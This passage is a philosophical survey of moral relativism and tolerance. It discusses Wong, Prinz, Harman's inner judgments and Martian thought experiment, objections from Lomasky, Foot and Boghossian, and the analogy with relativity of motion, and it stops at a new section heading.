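Williams does not defend colonialism, and he acknowledges that people have often interfered with other societies more brutally than the practices they were trying to stop. But he argues that the nature of morality cannot by itself imply that nobody should ever interfere. When Cortez's men came upon the Aztecs' sacrificial temples, they were horrified, and Williams thinks it would be absurd to dismiss their horror as merely parochial. The objection that they had no right to be in Mexico may be right, but it is also a nonrelative moral judgment, and it does not settle what they should have done once they were there. Similarly, a burglar who finds the owner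 of the house trying to murder somebody is not obliged to stay out of it just because he is trespassing.

### Wong's justification principle

David Wong replies by adding a moral premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle he proposed in 1984 is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.

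Suppose our society recognizes a right to free speech and another society restricts its press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, each may be right by its own standard. Any justification we gave for interfering might then appeal to values that have authority for us but not for them, and neither logic nor the facts would give them a reason to accept it. Under the principle, we should then leave their press laws alone. If a single morality were true and any rational, well-informed person could see this, we could justify interfering in more cases. So relativism contributes to the argument for tolerance, although it would not support tolerance without the principle.

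This argument is much better than the 1947 Statement's, because one of its premises contains an "ought". But we can still ask whose standard that "ought" refers to. If it is relative to a particular standard, the argument gives a reason for tolerance only to societies that accept the principle. It is also unclear whether a relativist can keep the principle, since Wong derived it from Kant, who rejected relativism. Wong thinks there may be other grounds for it.

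It also matters whom we must justify ourselves to, because the society that restricts its press contains editors as well as censors. We may be unable to give a censor a reason he could accept, but he may be equally unable to give one to the editor whose newspaper he closes. If the principle applies to him, he is already violating it, so it seems odd that it should protect him from us. If it applies only to us, it protects him but not the editor. Wong could reply that many editors share their community's values and would accept the restriction, but this is less plausible for the victims of human sacrifice.

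In later work Wong relies less on relativism. *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* defines moral relativism as the thesis that no single morality is true or most justified, though in the version Wong defends, not every morality is true or most justified. He argues that, because serious moral disagreement is inevitable, any adequate morality will include what he calls accommodation, a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relationships with people we disagree with. Accommodation would apply to every society, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because of the universal part of Wong's theory, the claim that one function of any morality is to promote cooperation.

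### Whether relativists are more tolerant

Another relativist, Jesse Prinz, claims that relativism makes people more tolerant even though it gives them no reason to be. This claim by itself avoids the problem about "ought", but he also counts the effect as an advantage of relativism, and that presupposes that tolerance is good.

Prinz's claim is causal, but most of the evidence is correlational. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) review the earlier studies in *Signaling (in)tolerance*. Collier-Spruel and colleagues found in 2019 that measures of relativism and tolerance were highly correlated. Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people who regarded a moral issue as objective tended to be much less comfortable with someone who disagreed with them about it. But these correlations might arise because tolerant people find relativism attractive. Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) experimentally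 manipulated people's tolerance of other groups and found that this reduced their belief in objective morality. That is evidence that tolerance affects people's views about morality, but Prinz needs evidence that those views affect tolerance.

Moss and colleagues studied how people see relativists. In the first of five studies, they showed 210 American participants an answer that a man called John had supposedly given in a survey. For 102 participants, John's answer was that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. For the other 108, it was that each person can be correct by their own moral standards. Participants rated John on seven-point scales, and those who saw the relativist answer thought he was more tolerant and empathic, had a better moral character and would make a better friend, neighbour or colleague. In the second study, each participant rated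 both a relativist and an objectivist. The results were similar, except that participants thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

These findings are about how people saw John. The tolerance score combined ratings of how respectful, intolerant, closed-minded and judgmental he seemed, but it did not measure whether he would interfere with anyone. A person can think there is only one correct answer about polygamy and still oppose a law against it.

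In the third study, which used particular moral issues, the ratings depended on whether the person being rated agreed with the participant. Moss and colleagues had expected this, since an ally who thinks our opponents may also be right can seem uncommitted. In the fourth study, participants who were asked to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them adjusted how relativist their answers were to suit that person. But in the fifth, telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is uncertain how much reputation influences the views people express when nobody asks them to make a good impression.

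Moss and colleagues suggest that relativism may seem tolerant because it ends arguments, much as people end an argument about food by saying that taste is subjective. They leave open whether people who kept arguing would eventually understand each other better and become more tolerant.

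## Visitors from space who have no reason to spare us

Wong's principle concerns whether we could justify ourselves to people who do not share our values. Harman had already considered agents to whom our values mean nothing. His 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", which appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), describes intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness. That an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies whom we had to drive off or even destroy.

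Another of Harman's examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up learning to honour the members of "the family" and to despise everyone else. His current job is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. Our arguments against it would only amuse him, unless we pointed out a practical difficulty such as the risk of getting caught. Harman thinks that calling the murder wrong of this man, or saying that he ought not to commit it, would be "a misuse of language", but that we can call him a criminal and say that the police should hunt him down.

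Harman also thinks it sounds odd, and somehow too weak, to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He argues that this kind of judgment depends on whether the agent could have responded to the moral considerations behind it, and Hitler's actions showed that he was "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations". Harman rejects the explanation that the crime was simply too enormous, because Stalin also murdered on a vast scale. An admirer might believe that Stalin foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them, and went ahead in anguish because the alternative seemed even worse. That admirer could easily say that it was still wrong of Stalin to do it.

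### Inner judgments

Harman calls "He ought not to have done it" and "It was wrong of him" inner judgments. They relate a person to something he did or might do, and we make them only about people we think our moral considerations could motivate. Calling someone evil, inhuman, a traitor or an enemy is not an inner judgment and does not imply that he had any reason to act differently. Harman's relativism in this paper covers only inner judgments, and he takes no position on whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

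The same words can express different kinds of judgment. "They ought not to go around killing people", said of Murder, Incorporated, could mean that we wouldn't expect it of them, that it is against their interests, that it is terrible that they do it, or that it is wrong of them to do it. Only the last is an inner judgment. So Harman can say that the killing of Ortcutt was wrong, and that it is terrible that such things happen, without saying that it was wrong *of* the killer to kill him.

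This distinction is subtle, and one of Harman's own footnotes makes it seem even more so. He credits Thomas Nagel with observing that we would not say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people just because the deaths were terrible. We might say it if we thought the authorities should have evacuated the area. So when we say that something ought not to have happened, we often assume that somebody ought to have acted differently. In Ortcutt's case the obvious person is the killer, but Harman can only point to others, such as the police.

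### From "ought" to an agreement

Harman's argument that inner judgments are relative can be set out in five steps:

1. A speaker who makes the inner judgment that an agent ought to do something implies that the agent has reasons to do it, and endorses those reasons.
2. An agent's reasons come from his goals, desires or intentions. Being rational is not enough to supply them.
3. So the speaker presupposes that the agent has certain motivating attitudes, which the speaker and the audience share.
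4. In moral judgments, these attitudes are intentions to keep to an agreement, on the understanding that other people intend to keep to it too.
5. So an inner moral judgment presupposes an agreement that the agent, the speaker and the audience share.

The visitors from space have no such intention, so an inner judgment about them presupposes something false. Step 2 rules out Kant's view that reason can motivate us by itself. Harman assumes that Kant was wrong about this and leaves the argument for another occasion. He offers step 4 as a hypothesis and says he cannot prove it.

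He writes the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought (A, D, C, M), where A is an agent, D is a type of act, C is a set of considerations and M is a set of motivating attitudes. It means roughly that, given A's attitudes M and the considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing D.

Brogaard's *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* applies this to the sentence "Jane ought to return the book she borrowed". A is Jane, and D is returning the book. C might be her promise to return it, and M is the relevant attitudes the speaker shares with the audience, such as an intention to keep promises as long as others do. The sentence then means that, given that Jane has this intention and made this promise, the best reasons support her returning the book. If Jane has never cared about promises, the speaker has presupposed something false about her.

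Harman is a relativist because he holds that "ought" depends on the attitudes M. Nobody would call its dependence on the considerations C relativism. In Harman's example of dependence on C, someone ought to go to a board meeting, considering that he promised to, and ought to go to a funeral at the same time, considering that he is the only living relative. What he ought to do all things considered may be unclear. Harman thinks we rarely notice the dependence on M because everyone in a conversation normally shares those attitudes. It becomes noticeable when a speaker invokes attitudes he lacks. A spy whose friend has found him out might say, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't." Harman does not count this reporting use of a moral word as an inner judgment.

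So Harman's answer to "wrong according to whom?" combines the two kinds of relativism that Lyons separated, because the standard has to be both the speaker's and the agent's. In his 1978 paper, Harman points out that relativists with different moralities will therefore seldom contradict each other about the same agent, since each would have to presuppose that the agent accepts the same morality as he does. Claudia's case would usually not arise, because if she does not share Alice's norms about abortion, Alice should not say that it was wrong of her.

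### Evidence for the agreement

The agreement in step 4 is an ongoing state rather than a single event. People agree, in Harman's sense, as long as each intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend the same. They may be unable to say what they have agreed to, just as members of an orchestra can recognise a breach of their understanding without being able to state that understanding in general terms.

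His evidence for such an agreement is that most of us think it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. For example, a doctor should not cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, since five people presumably deserve more sympathy than one. But if morality is a bargain between people of unequal wealth and strength, they would probably settle on a strict rule against harm and a weaker rule about helping. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, while a strong rule of mutual aid would require the rich and strong to give a lot and get little back.

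Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), repeats an objection by Christopher New. A strong but poor man has little to fear from a weak but rich one and could take his money, so the strong man gains nothing by agreeing not to harm him. Harman answered that the rich can afford armies. Lomasky replies in *Relativism and Rights* (1980) that the poor usually outnumber the rich, which is also a kind of strength, and that nobody can predict the outcome of such a bargain without knowing much more about the bargainers. He also thinks people would lose some confidence in their rule about helping if they learned that it was merely the best the poor could get.

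Lomasky prefers to explain the difference between harming and not helping with natural rights, which protect each person's freedom to lead his own life. Harman replied in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980) that relativism is compatible with natural rights and gives them their only plausible foundation. Lomasky's answer seems decisive if natural rights are rights people have simply because they are people, because rights that depend on an agreement belong only to those whom the agreement protects.

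Even if Harman is right about the bargain, he has explained only why our morality contains a strict rule against harm. He has not shown that we can apply the rule only to people who took part in the bargain. Traffic laws also result from bargaining, and they apply to tourists who had no part in it.

Harman accepts some uncomfortable consequences of his view. He imagines two societies with hereditary slavery. In one, everyone shares moral principles that condemn slavery, but a myth that slaves are subhuman hides this. We can say it was wrong of these owners to own slaves, because they accept the principles we are appealing to. In the other society, nothing in the owners' moral understanding counts against slavery, even once they know all the facts. We can say that this society is unjust and that its slavery ought not to exist, but not that it was wrong of the owners to own slaves.

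He doubts that a society of the second kind is likely, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is arbitrary, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But the owners' desires and their reluctance to change may outweigh this pressure. Slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which could make it rational for the owners to accept a new agreement that includes the slaves. So whether slavery is wrong *of the owners* may come to depend on how frightening the slaves are. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt step 4.

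### The Martians in the classroom

Harman came to think that a significant number of ordinary people may be relativists. The philosopher Stephen Stich wanted to test this across cultures but could not tell what would count as evidence. Harman had explained relativism partly as a claim about the best way to assign truth conditions to moral judgments. In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* Stich complains that neither his grandmother nor a new philosophy student would have any clear idea what that meant.

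Harman replied by describing the kinds of conversation he had had with students. He asks them to suppose that Martians land on Earth and that none of our weapons can hurt them. The Martians do not care about human beings in any way and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming us. Would it be wrong of them to harm us? (Their invulnerability matters because it removes any fear of retaliation, and with it any motive to bargain with us.)

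Some students say that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm us, and that we can't say they morally ought to refrain. Harman takes this answer as strong evidence that these students are relativists.

Other students say that it would be wrong, and that the Martians have a moral reason not to do it. When Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason at all, they give up the claim about the reason. He then asks whether something can be wrong of the Martians if they have no reason not to do it, and the students give up the claim that it would be wrong. Harman is inclined to think that only a relativist could have this conversation.

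A student may also start the same way but refuse to back down. She says she thought he meant that the Martians had no self-interested reason to spare us, and she doesn't see how they could lack a moral one. Harman takes this as strong evidence that she is not a relativist.

The test is ingenious but less reliable than Harman suggests. A student who says no might think the Martians are no more moral agents than tigers are. A non-relativist can agree with this, and Harman's own definition of normative relativism requires that anyone exempt from one moral demand be subject to others. A student who changes their answer may just be deferring to a professor who has asked the same question twice. Harman also does not describe a student who accepts that the Martians have no reason to spare us but insists that it would still be wrong of them not to. He says the test assumes a connection between morality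 and reasons, so it cannot be used to argue with someone who rejects that connection.

### Whether the judgments are senseless or only useless

Lomasky doubts that inner judgments about the Murder, Incorporated employee misuse language. He begins with cases in which an inner judgment makes no sense. If a friend runs over a pedestrian, we can sensibly tell him that he ought not to have done it, even if it turns out that his brakes had failed, but we can't sensibly say this to his station wagon. If a stranger frightens a child by stroking the child's hair, and we learn that brain damage prevents the stranger from understanding what he did or responding to any criticism of it, we should stop saying that he acted wrongly.

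The killer is different because he responds to some inner judgments. If we told him that everyone has a job to do and that he ought to go and kill Ortcutt, he would understand and agree, and might even be encouraged. Lomasky argues that if "You ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense, its denial should make sense too.

Harman could answer that the encouragement appeals to the killer's loyalty to the family, while the criticism appeals to a concern for Ortcutt that the killer does not have. But this answer uses Harman's theory to interpret the examples. Lomasky objects to arguments of this kind because the examples were supposed to be evidence for the theory.

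He also considers what we might say to other people about the killer. A follower of Kant, for example, might be appalled by the murder but worry that the killer has promised to commit it and should keep his promise. If this person respects our moral judgment, there is some point in telling him that the killer ought not to do it. This remark is about the same man and act as the one that merely amused the killer. Lomasky concludes that criticising the killer to his face is useless but not senseless, and that we avoid it because we usually make such judgments to influence what people do.

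This seems right about the killer, and the comparison between Hitler and Stalin does not help Harman much. In the admirer's story, Stalin is more responsive to morality than Hitler, but he is also less wicked, because he is trying to prevent a greater disaster. To separate responsiveness from wickedness, we need someone who feels the full force of the case against mass murder and orders it anyway, for money. "It was wrong of him" sounds too weak for this man as well, although moral considerations could have moved him. So the phrase may sound weak only because it is an understatement.

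Judging by Lomasky's rejoinder, Harman's reply to him dealt with rights and with harming and helping, not with the station wagon. But Harman's position had already changed, which made the linguistic examples less important. Although he still said in 1978 that judging an agent by a morality the agent does not accept is always a misuse of language, his account by then covered only relativists' use of moral words. On that account, the oddness of "It was wrong of Hitler" results from adopting relativism and can't be a reason to adopt it. Harman needs other support for the link between wrongness and reasons, and his later comparison of wrongness with motion does not provide it.

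### Whether wrongness requires a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes the underlying problem as a conflict between three claims, each of which many people find plausible:

- Some acts, such as ordering a genocide, are wrong for anyone, whatever they want.
- An act is wrong for someone only if there is a reason for that person not to do it.
- There is a reason for someone to do something only if it would serve some desire that he has.

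If all three claims were true, Hitler must have had some desire that sparing the Jews would have served, but it seems possible that he had none. Harman rejects the first claim. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce reject it too, but they conclude that nothing is morally wrong for anyone.

Philippa Foot rejected the second claim in a 1972 paper. On her view, an act can be wrong of someone who has no reason to avoid it, so we can condemn the visitors from space and the killer without finding anything in their psychology that gives them a reason to act differently. Harman replied in 1978 that this would make moral demands too much like legal ones. A law applies to everyone in a certain place, including people who have no reason to obey it. We might say that such a person has a legal obligation, but Harman thinks we would not say that "legally" he ought to obey, because we use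 "ought", unlike "obligation", to talk about reasons.

This point is reasonable about "ought" but less convincing about "wrong". Someone who agrees with Foot could stop saying that the killer ought not to shoot Ortcutt and still say that it would be wrong of him to do so.

Frankena objects that the argument from moral demands to motives rests on a confusion between reasons that would motivate the killer and reasons to think that he ought not to shoot. Harman replies that appealing to the second kind of reason is circular. To think that you ought to do something is to think that you have reasons to do it. If those reasons are only reasons to think that you ought to do it, we have not explained what thinking that you ought to do it means.

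Tilley (2004) gives Harman some help here in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, arguing that a reason *for* someone to do something differs from both evidence that he ought to do it and a motive he already has. Suppose Pryce, whose moral judgments are nearly always correct, has asked us to remind him that he ought to return Rae's stolen ring. His request is evidence that he ought to return it, but not a reason for him to do so. Or suppose Peg wants to take an English course, and the only one available is E101, which she mistakenly thinks isn't an English course. There is a reason for her to enrol in E101, although she has no motive to.

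With reasons of this kind, the argument does not depend on an ambiguity. A person morally ought to do something only if there is a reason for her to do it. A fact is such a reason only if it could move her if she knew about it and were fully rational. And it could move her only if she has a suitable desire. Tilley concludes that Frankena's objection fails, but he doesn't claim that the argument is sound. For most of the paper he assumes the last premise, which Kant denied.

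If we deny it, we can say that the visitors do have moral reasons to spare us. Michael Smith thinks that all agents would end up with the same desires if they were fully informed and resolved the conflicts among the desires they already had. If he is right, even beings who now care nothing for us have a reason not to harm us, because they would want to spare us if they thought about it properly. Joyce replies that the desires agents would end up with depend on the desires they start with. Christine Korsgaard thinks that a rational agent acts consistently on general principles that make up the agent's conception of who she is, and that such an agent's reasons do not depend on what she happens to want.

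MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests that much depends on whether reasoning well means only being consistent and coherent. If it does, Joyce seems to have the stronger argument, because it is hard to see how a being that had never cared about humans would be inconsistent if it went on not caring. But reasoning well may also include recognising that suffering matters, whoever is suffering. In that case the visitors are making a mistake, and the student who refused to back down was right to say that Harman's story is impossible as he tells it. Harman can stipulate that the Martians don't care about us, but it follows that they have no reason to spare us only if step 2 is true.

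When we blame someone for acting wrongly, we seem to imply that he had a reason to act differently. This seems to favour the view that an act is wrong only if the person had a reason not to do it. Bernard Williams, who also thought that reasons depend on an agent's motivations, suggested that blame can sometimes create the reason it seems to presuppose. A man who is indifferent to his victims may still want other people's respect, and our blame gives him a reason to behave better in order to keep it. Blame might work this way on some criminals, but not on Martians who do not care what we think of them.

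But people may deserve blame even if they had no reason to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion by Nomy Arpaly that people can deserve blame because their acts come from a character that lacts certain concerns. This would explain why we blame the killer but not a tiger, which has no character in the relevant sense. It would also let us say that the murder was wrong of him despite his indifference to Ortcutt, because the indifference is what we blame him for. We could say the same about the visitors from space if they have characters in this sense, whatever they would call moral.

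## Whether wrongness is relative in the way motion is

Harman's later defence of relativism relies more on a comparison with physics than on what it would be odd to say about Hitler. Suppose a passenger is sitting on a train travelling at a steady 100 kilometres an hour. She is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Someone who knows both facts and still asks whether she is *really* moving has nothing more to learn. Each answer is correct relative to a frame of reference (roughly, whatever we treat as fixed when we measure motion), and nothing in physics makes the track's frame more correct than the carriage's.

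*Lessons from Einstein on Ethics* (2005), a set of MIT course slides, uses the example of a train passenger to distinguish diversity from disagreement. The passenger says she is sitting still and someone beside the track says she is moving fast, but nobody would do research to find out which of them is correct.

Simultaneity is relative too, which is more surprising. Boghossian recounts Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a moving boxcar who sends one beam of light towards the front wall and another towards the back, just as he passes an observer on a station platform. For the man, the beams hit the walls at the same time, but for the observer, the back wall is moving towards its beam and the front wall is moving away from its beam, so the light hits the back wall first. Neither is mistaken, because events in different places are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference.

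Harman thinks wrongness is relative in the way motion is. In a 1996 book with Judith Jarvis Thomson, he proposed a formula for the truth conditions of moral judgments, or what must be the case for them to be true. When assigning truth conditions, he says, we should treat "It would be morally wrong of P to D" as short for the same sentence with "In relation to moral framework M" in front of it. Here P is a person, D is an act, and a moral framework is what this report calls a moral standard.

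The comparison with motion shows what moral relativism might look like but is not evidence that it is true. *Einstein for Everyone*, the notes for a university course, questions the popular argument that because physical quantities are relative, right and wrong must be relative too. Not all physical quantities are relative, since the speed of light in a vacuum is the same in every steadily moving frame. Physicists also had a good reason to give up absolute motion, because no experiment inside a smoothly running carriage can reveal whether it is moving. Harman needs a comparable reason to give up absolute wrongness, and moral disagreement alone does not provide one.

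### A claim about the world

Harman says relativism is primarily a claim about right and wrong, though his formula looks like a claim about language. One good reason for this is that people who talked about motion before Galileo, or about simultaneity before Einstein, did not mean anything about frames of reference. If they had, as Boghossian points out, Einstein could have made his discovery by studying what words mean, and it would not have surprised anyone.

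The other reason is that a claim about meaning would be too weak. Even if every English speaker who says "wrong" means "wrong by our standard", there could still be an absolute fact that Paul ought not to steal Mark's car, which English speakers had never found a way to talk about. Boghossian thinks any real relativism should rule this out, so relativists have to deny that there are such facts, whatever they think moral words mean.

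Harman became less attached to the formula. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* reports that he said in a seminar that Thomson had perhaps influenced it too much. He offered a different account, in which people have different moral frameworks, moral claims are true or false relative to a framework, and no framework is itself true or false. By 2015 he agreed that it was not a good idea to think of relativism as a claim about the logical form of moral judgments. He now called relativism a version of moral realism, because he thought moralities are real in much the same way as languages. This is looser than the usual sense of moral realism, since French would not exist if nobody had ever spoken it, though a textbook can still be wrong about French grammar.

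### What absolutists get right

Most people who make moral judgments have never heard of Harman's formula, and some firmly believe that wrongness is absolute. Suppose someone who believes this says it was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car. If relativism is true, an error theorist will say that her judgment is false, as is every similar judgment she has made.

Harman would rather count a speaker's moral judgment as true if it is correct relative to the salient framework, which will usually be the speaker's own. Suppose a medieval sailor believes that the Earth is absolutely at rest and says that his ship is moving. He is responding to the ship's motion relative to the shore, whether he realizes it or not, and it seems perverse to say that he is wrong every time. Harman makes a similar point about someone who thinks the grammar of his own dialect is the only correct one. What this person says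 about his own sentences may be true, but he is wrong to say that speakers of other dialects are making mistakes.

Harman thinks it would be "mean-spirited" to accuse our ancestors of getting almost everything about motion wrong. Boghossian replies that we can say this without being unkind, because their false beliefs may have been justified and even ingenious. Harman also has to attribute a mistake to them, since on his account they did not know the truth conditions of their own judgments. And this kind of charity could make almost any false claim count as true. When people used to say that the soul had left the body, they meant that a non-physical substance had departed. We could make their remarks true by deciding that the truth conditions concern loss of consciousness, but this would be absurd.

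People who said that a soul had departed were presumably quite good at detecting loss of consciousness, so responding to something real can't be enough to make a judgment true. It also seems to matter whether the real thing can serve the purpose of the thing people believed in. Motion relative to the shore tells the sailor when he will arrive, which is most of what he wanted to know. But a soul was supposed to go to heaven, and loss of consciousness involves nothing that could do so. Whether we should call the absolutist's judgment about Paul true therefore depends on whether wrongness relative to a framework can serve the purposes for which she needs wrongness.

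A critic named Riva suggested to Harman that absolutists' judgments might all be false even though it would be misleading to say so. Suppose someone says, "The man drinking the martini is a philosopher", about a philosopher who is drinking water from a martini glass. The remark is not true, but anyone who simply called it false would give the impression that the man was not a philosopher. Harman replied that he and Riva could perhaps agree that absolutists' judgments always lack one property and have another whenever they are correct relative to the absolutist's framework. The remaining question is which of the two properties to call "truth".

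This makes the dispute with the error theorist look rather verbal, and it strengthens Stich's complaint about the phrase "assigning truth conditions". Stich finds the phrase obscure, and he also asks what assigning truth conditions is for and what would make one assignment better than another. He accepts that Harman might have good answers but thinks nobody can assess the formula without them. Harman replies that grandmothers and new students are quite good at telling whether someone's judgments about motion are right. They are, but they normally share a frame of reference with the person they are assessing, so they don't have to choose between Harman's assignment and the error theorist's. Harman's is better if we want to record what the absolutist got right about Paul, while the error theorist's is better if we want to know whether the world is as the absolutist believes it to be.

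### "'p' is true if and only if p"

Stich's second objection comes from deflationism about truth. Deflationists think that to call a sentence true is just another way of asserting it, so "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Harman explains the difficulty using two absolutists. Jack, a vegetarian, says that eating meat is morally wrong, and Jill, who is not a vegetarian, says it is not. Each judgment is correct relative to the speaker's framework, so Harman counts both as true. But then it seems to follow that eating meat both is and is not wrong.

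Harman answers that the deflationist's rule does not apply to claims that depend on an index. If Jack truly says "I am sick", it does not follow that Harman is sick. Jill, on Saturn, can truly say that Harman is moving even though he is sitting still relative to his surroundings. In the same way, Harman can count Jack's judgment as true without agreeing that eating meat is wrong.

This deals with Jack and Jill, but Stich's own version needs only one person. Suppose he accepts that it is wrong to kill animals for food. By the deflationist's rule, he should also accept that "It is wrong to kill animals for food" is true. That claim is part of his moral framework, so it is hard to see how he could agree with Harman that no framework is true. Here the same person makes and assesses the claim, so it does not help that "I am sick" can be true when Jack says it and false when Harman says it.

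Harman could reply that his relativism does not need the claim that no framework is true. He defines absolutism as the view that a single set of moral demands applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to follow it. Stich can call his own principle true and still deny absolutism, just as someone can say a train is moving and deny that anything moves absolutely.

### Codes made of moral claims

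Boghossian's main objection is more serious. The track that the passenger is moving relative to is not a claim about motion, but a moral code (his term for a moral framework) seems to consist of claims about right and wrong. One of them is "Stealing is wrong", which is a more general version of "It was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car". If relativists say the claim about Paul is untrue until someone relativizes it, Boghossian argues, they have to say the same about the claims that make up the code.

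If these claims are untrue because they are false, it is hard to keep accepting a code that you believe to be false, or to explain why you should follow it rather than another false code. It is also doubtful that every code could be false, since one code prohibits slavery and another permits it. If it is false that slavery is prohibited, it seems to follow that slavery is permitted, which would be an absolute moral truth. An error theorist can deny that this follows, but Boghossian thinks it would be odd if relativism depended on such a contentious claim.

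Or the claims could be untrue because they are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than". Believing a fragment is no easier than believing a claim you think is false. The relativist would complete the fragment by referring to a moral code, but the code consists of more fragments, which need a code to complete them, and so on forever.

In physics, "moves relative to the track" replaces the old idea of simply moving and does not contain it, just as, in Boghossian's comparison, the concept *alternative* does not contain the concept *native*. By contrast, the claim that stealing is wrong according to a code contains the old claim that stealing is wrong and adds that the code implies it.

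Boghossian (2011) notes in *The Maze of Moral Relativism* that when people decided there were no witches, they didn't become relativists about them. Simultaneity relative to a frame of reference is recognizably a kind of simultaneity, but a witch according to the beliefs of the people of Salem is not a kind of witch. If wrongness according to a code is not a kind of wrongness either, then giving up absolute wrongness leads to nihilism. Velleman accepts that relativists have to meet this challenge. Besides denying that there is a universal morality, they must show that what is wrong for the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, is wrong in a genuinely moral sense.

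Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, replies that ordinary moral claims are incomplete in a much less damaging way than "Tom is taller than". If you ask people who say Otto was wrong to hit Mary which morality they mean, most will answer, "Ours, of course." They have no view about whether ours is the only valid morality or one of many, and they don't need one to accept its principles. A relativist adds that it is one of many, and replaces "wrong" with the single predicate "wrong-according-to-our-code", even in the principles of the code itself, so the new claim does not contain the old one, just as in physics.

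This is a good answer to the problem about believing fragments, though it might seem to make the regress worse, since the code now consists of principles that mention the code. Kusch says we already know roughly which acts the new predicate applies to, because we learned this when we learned the word "wrong". But knowing which acts those are does not explain why anyone should avoid them.

Kusch turns to an idea he finds in Harman and Wong, that people sometimes use moral words to express approval of a code rather than to talk about it. He writes "WRONG" in capitals for this use. Someone who says that it was WRONG of Otto to hit Mary is criticizing Otto, not just describing a code. But then the remark is a criticism because of the expressivism, and an expressivist could have said the same thing without mentioning codes.

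### Codes made of demands

Harman defines a framework as a set of moral *demands*, which suggests a different reply. A demand such as "Don't steal!" is neither true nor false, so there is no puzzle about how someone could accept it while believing it to be false. Boghossian raises several objections to this reply, some better than others.

One objection to treating moral codes as sets of demands is that demands can't express permissions. Rosen (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, suggests that a determined relativist about justified belief might answer Boghossian by saying that where the evidence permits a belief, the demand is to hold it or suspend judgment. Boghossian (2007), in a reply with the same title, objects that suspending judgment involves considering the matter, while a permission does not require anyone to consider or do anything. This seems right, but a relativist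 about morality could say that a code permits whatever it does not forbid. Or codes could include permissions as well as demands, since permissions don't describe anything either, as when a parent tells a child "You may go".

A harder problem is to say what makes a demand a *moral* one, since "Don't steal!" has the same form as "Don't wear brown shoes with that suit!" For rules about belief, Rosen suggests looking at why someone accepts them. A rule is about justification if the person would give it up on discovering that it led to unreliable beliefs. Boghossian answers that rules could then be correct or incorrect, so the relativist could no longer say that no system of rules is more correct than any other. The same would happen in ethics if a demand counted as moral because people accept it in order to live together peacefully, since some codes would achieve this better than others. Wong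 could accept that result, since he never claimed that all moralities are equally good.

Boghossian thinks another objection is probably the most important. If our code consists of demands, then "Stealing is wrong" must express the demand "Don't steal!", and "It was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car" must express a demand addressed to Paul. But a demand can't be false, so the relativist no longer has a reason to replace it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a rule can be a demand even if a statement about what it forbids is not. The rules of chess include the demand "Don't leave your king in check", but "That move is illegal" is a true or false statement about a move.

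Harman compares moralities with games such as football, whose rules people establish by convention. Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that people could not negotiate a moral convention unless they already understood words like "good" and "evil" and knew how to apply them. Boghossian himself later answered this objection in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, arguing that people can establish a norm without words, by punishing those who break it, teaching children not to break it and encouraging anger at those who do. The conventions of language must have begun in some such way, since nobody could have discussed them beforehand. If a moral code can be a practice, the people who follow it need not believe a set of general moral claims.

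But the fact that people follow a convention does not by itself give us a reason to follow it. Boghossian's example in *The Maze of Moral Relativism* is that guests ought to slurp their noodles in Xi'an, where it shows that they are enjoying the meal, and ought not to at Buckingham Palace. They have a reason to follow the local custom because, other things being equal, they ought not to offend their hosts, and this norm does not vary from place to place.

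By Harman's definition, a moral framework applies to a person only if that person has strong reasons to adhere to its demands, so Harman can say where its claim on that person comes from. If it was wrong of Paul to steal the car relative to a framework that applies to him, then Paul had strong reasons not to steal it. So we learn more from the judgment than what some code prohibits. This is a better answer to Boghossian than adding "which I accept" to the code, a change that Boghossian thinks merely makes the judgment a description of the speaker's own mind.

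However, Harman has not relativized the claim that Paul had strong reasons. If he relativizes it to another code, we can ask what authority that code has over Paul. If he does not, he accepts that there are absolute facts about what people have reason to do. Many people become relativists because they find such facts mysterious. Boghossian thinks everyone has to accept some of them anyway. Someone who argues that we should stop believing in facts about rationality assumes that the argument makes it rational to stop.

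Harman may not mind, since he has already used rationality to explain why different people are subject to different moral demands. He can be an absolutist about reasons and a relativist about morality. But then the comparison with motion gives his relativism much less support. His relativism is true only if there is no set of moral demands that everyone has strong reasons to follow, and that depends on whether beings like his Martians could have no reason to spare us.

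## Two people who disagree about eating meat

In Harman's example, Jack, a vegetarian, says "Eating meat is wrong," and Jill replies, "No, it isn't." Suppose they agree about how farms treat animals and what animals can feel, and both have thought hard about the question. Jack's moral standard forbids eating meat and Jill's permits it, so each is right by their own standard. Philosophers who accept all this still disagree about what Jack claimed and whether Jill denied it. They therefore also disagree about whether the question "Is eating meat wrong?" is incomplete without saying whose standard is meant.

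### "Wrong" as a word like "I"

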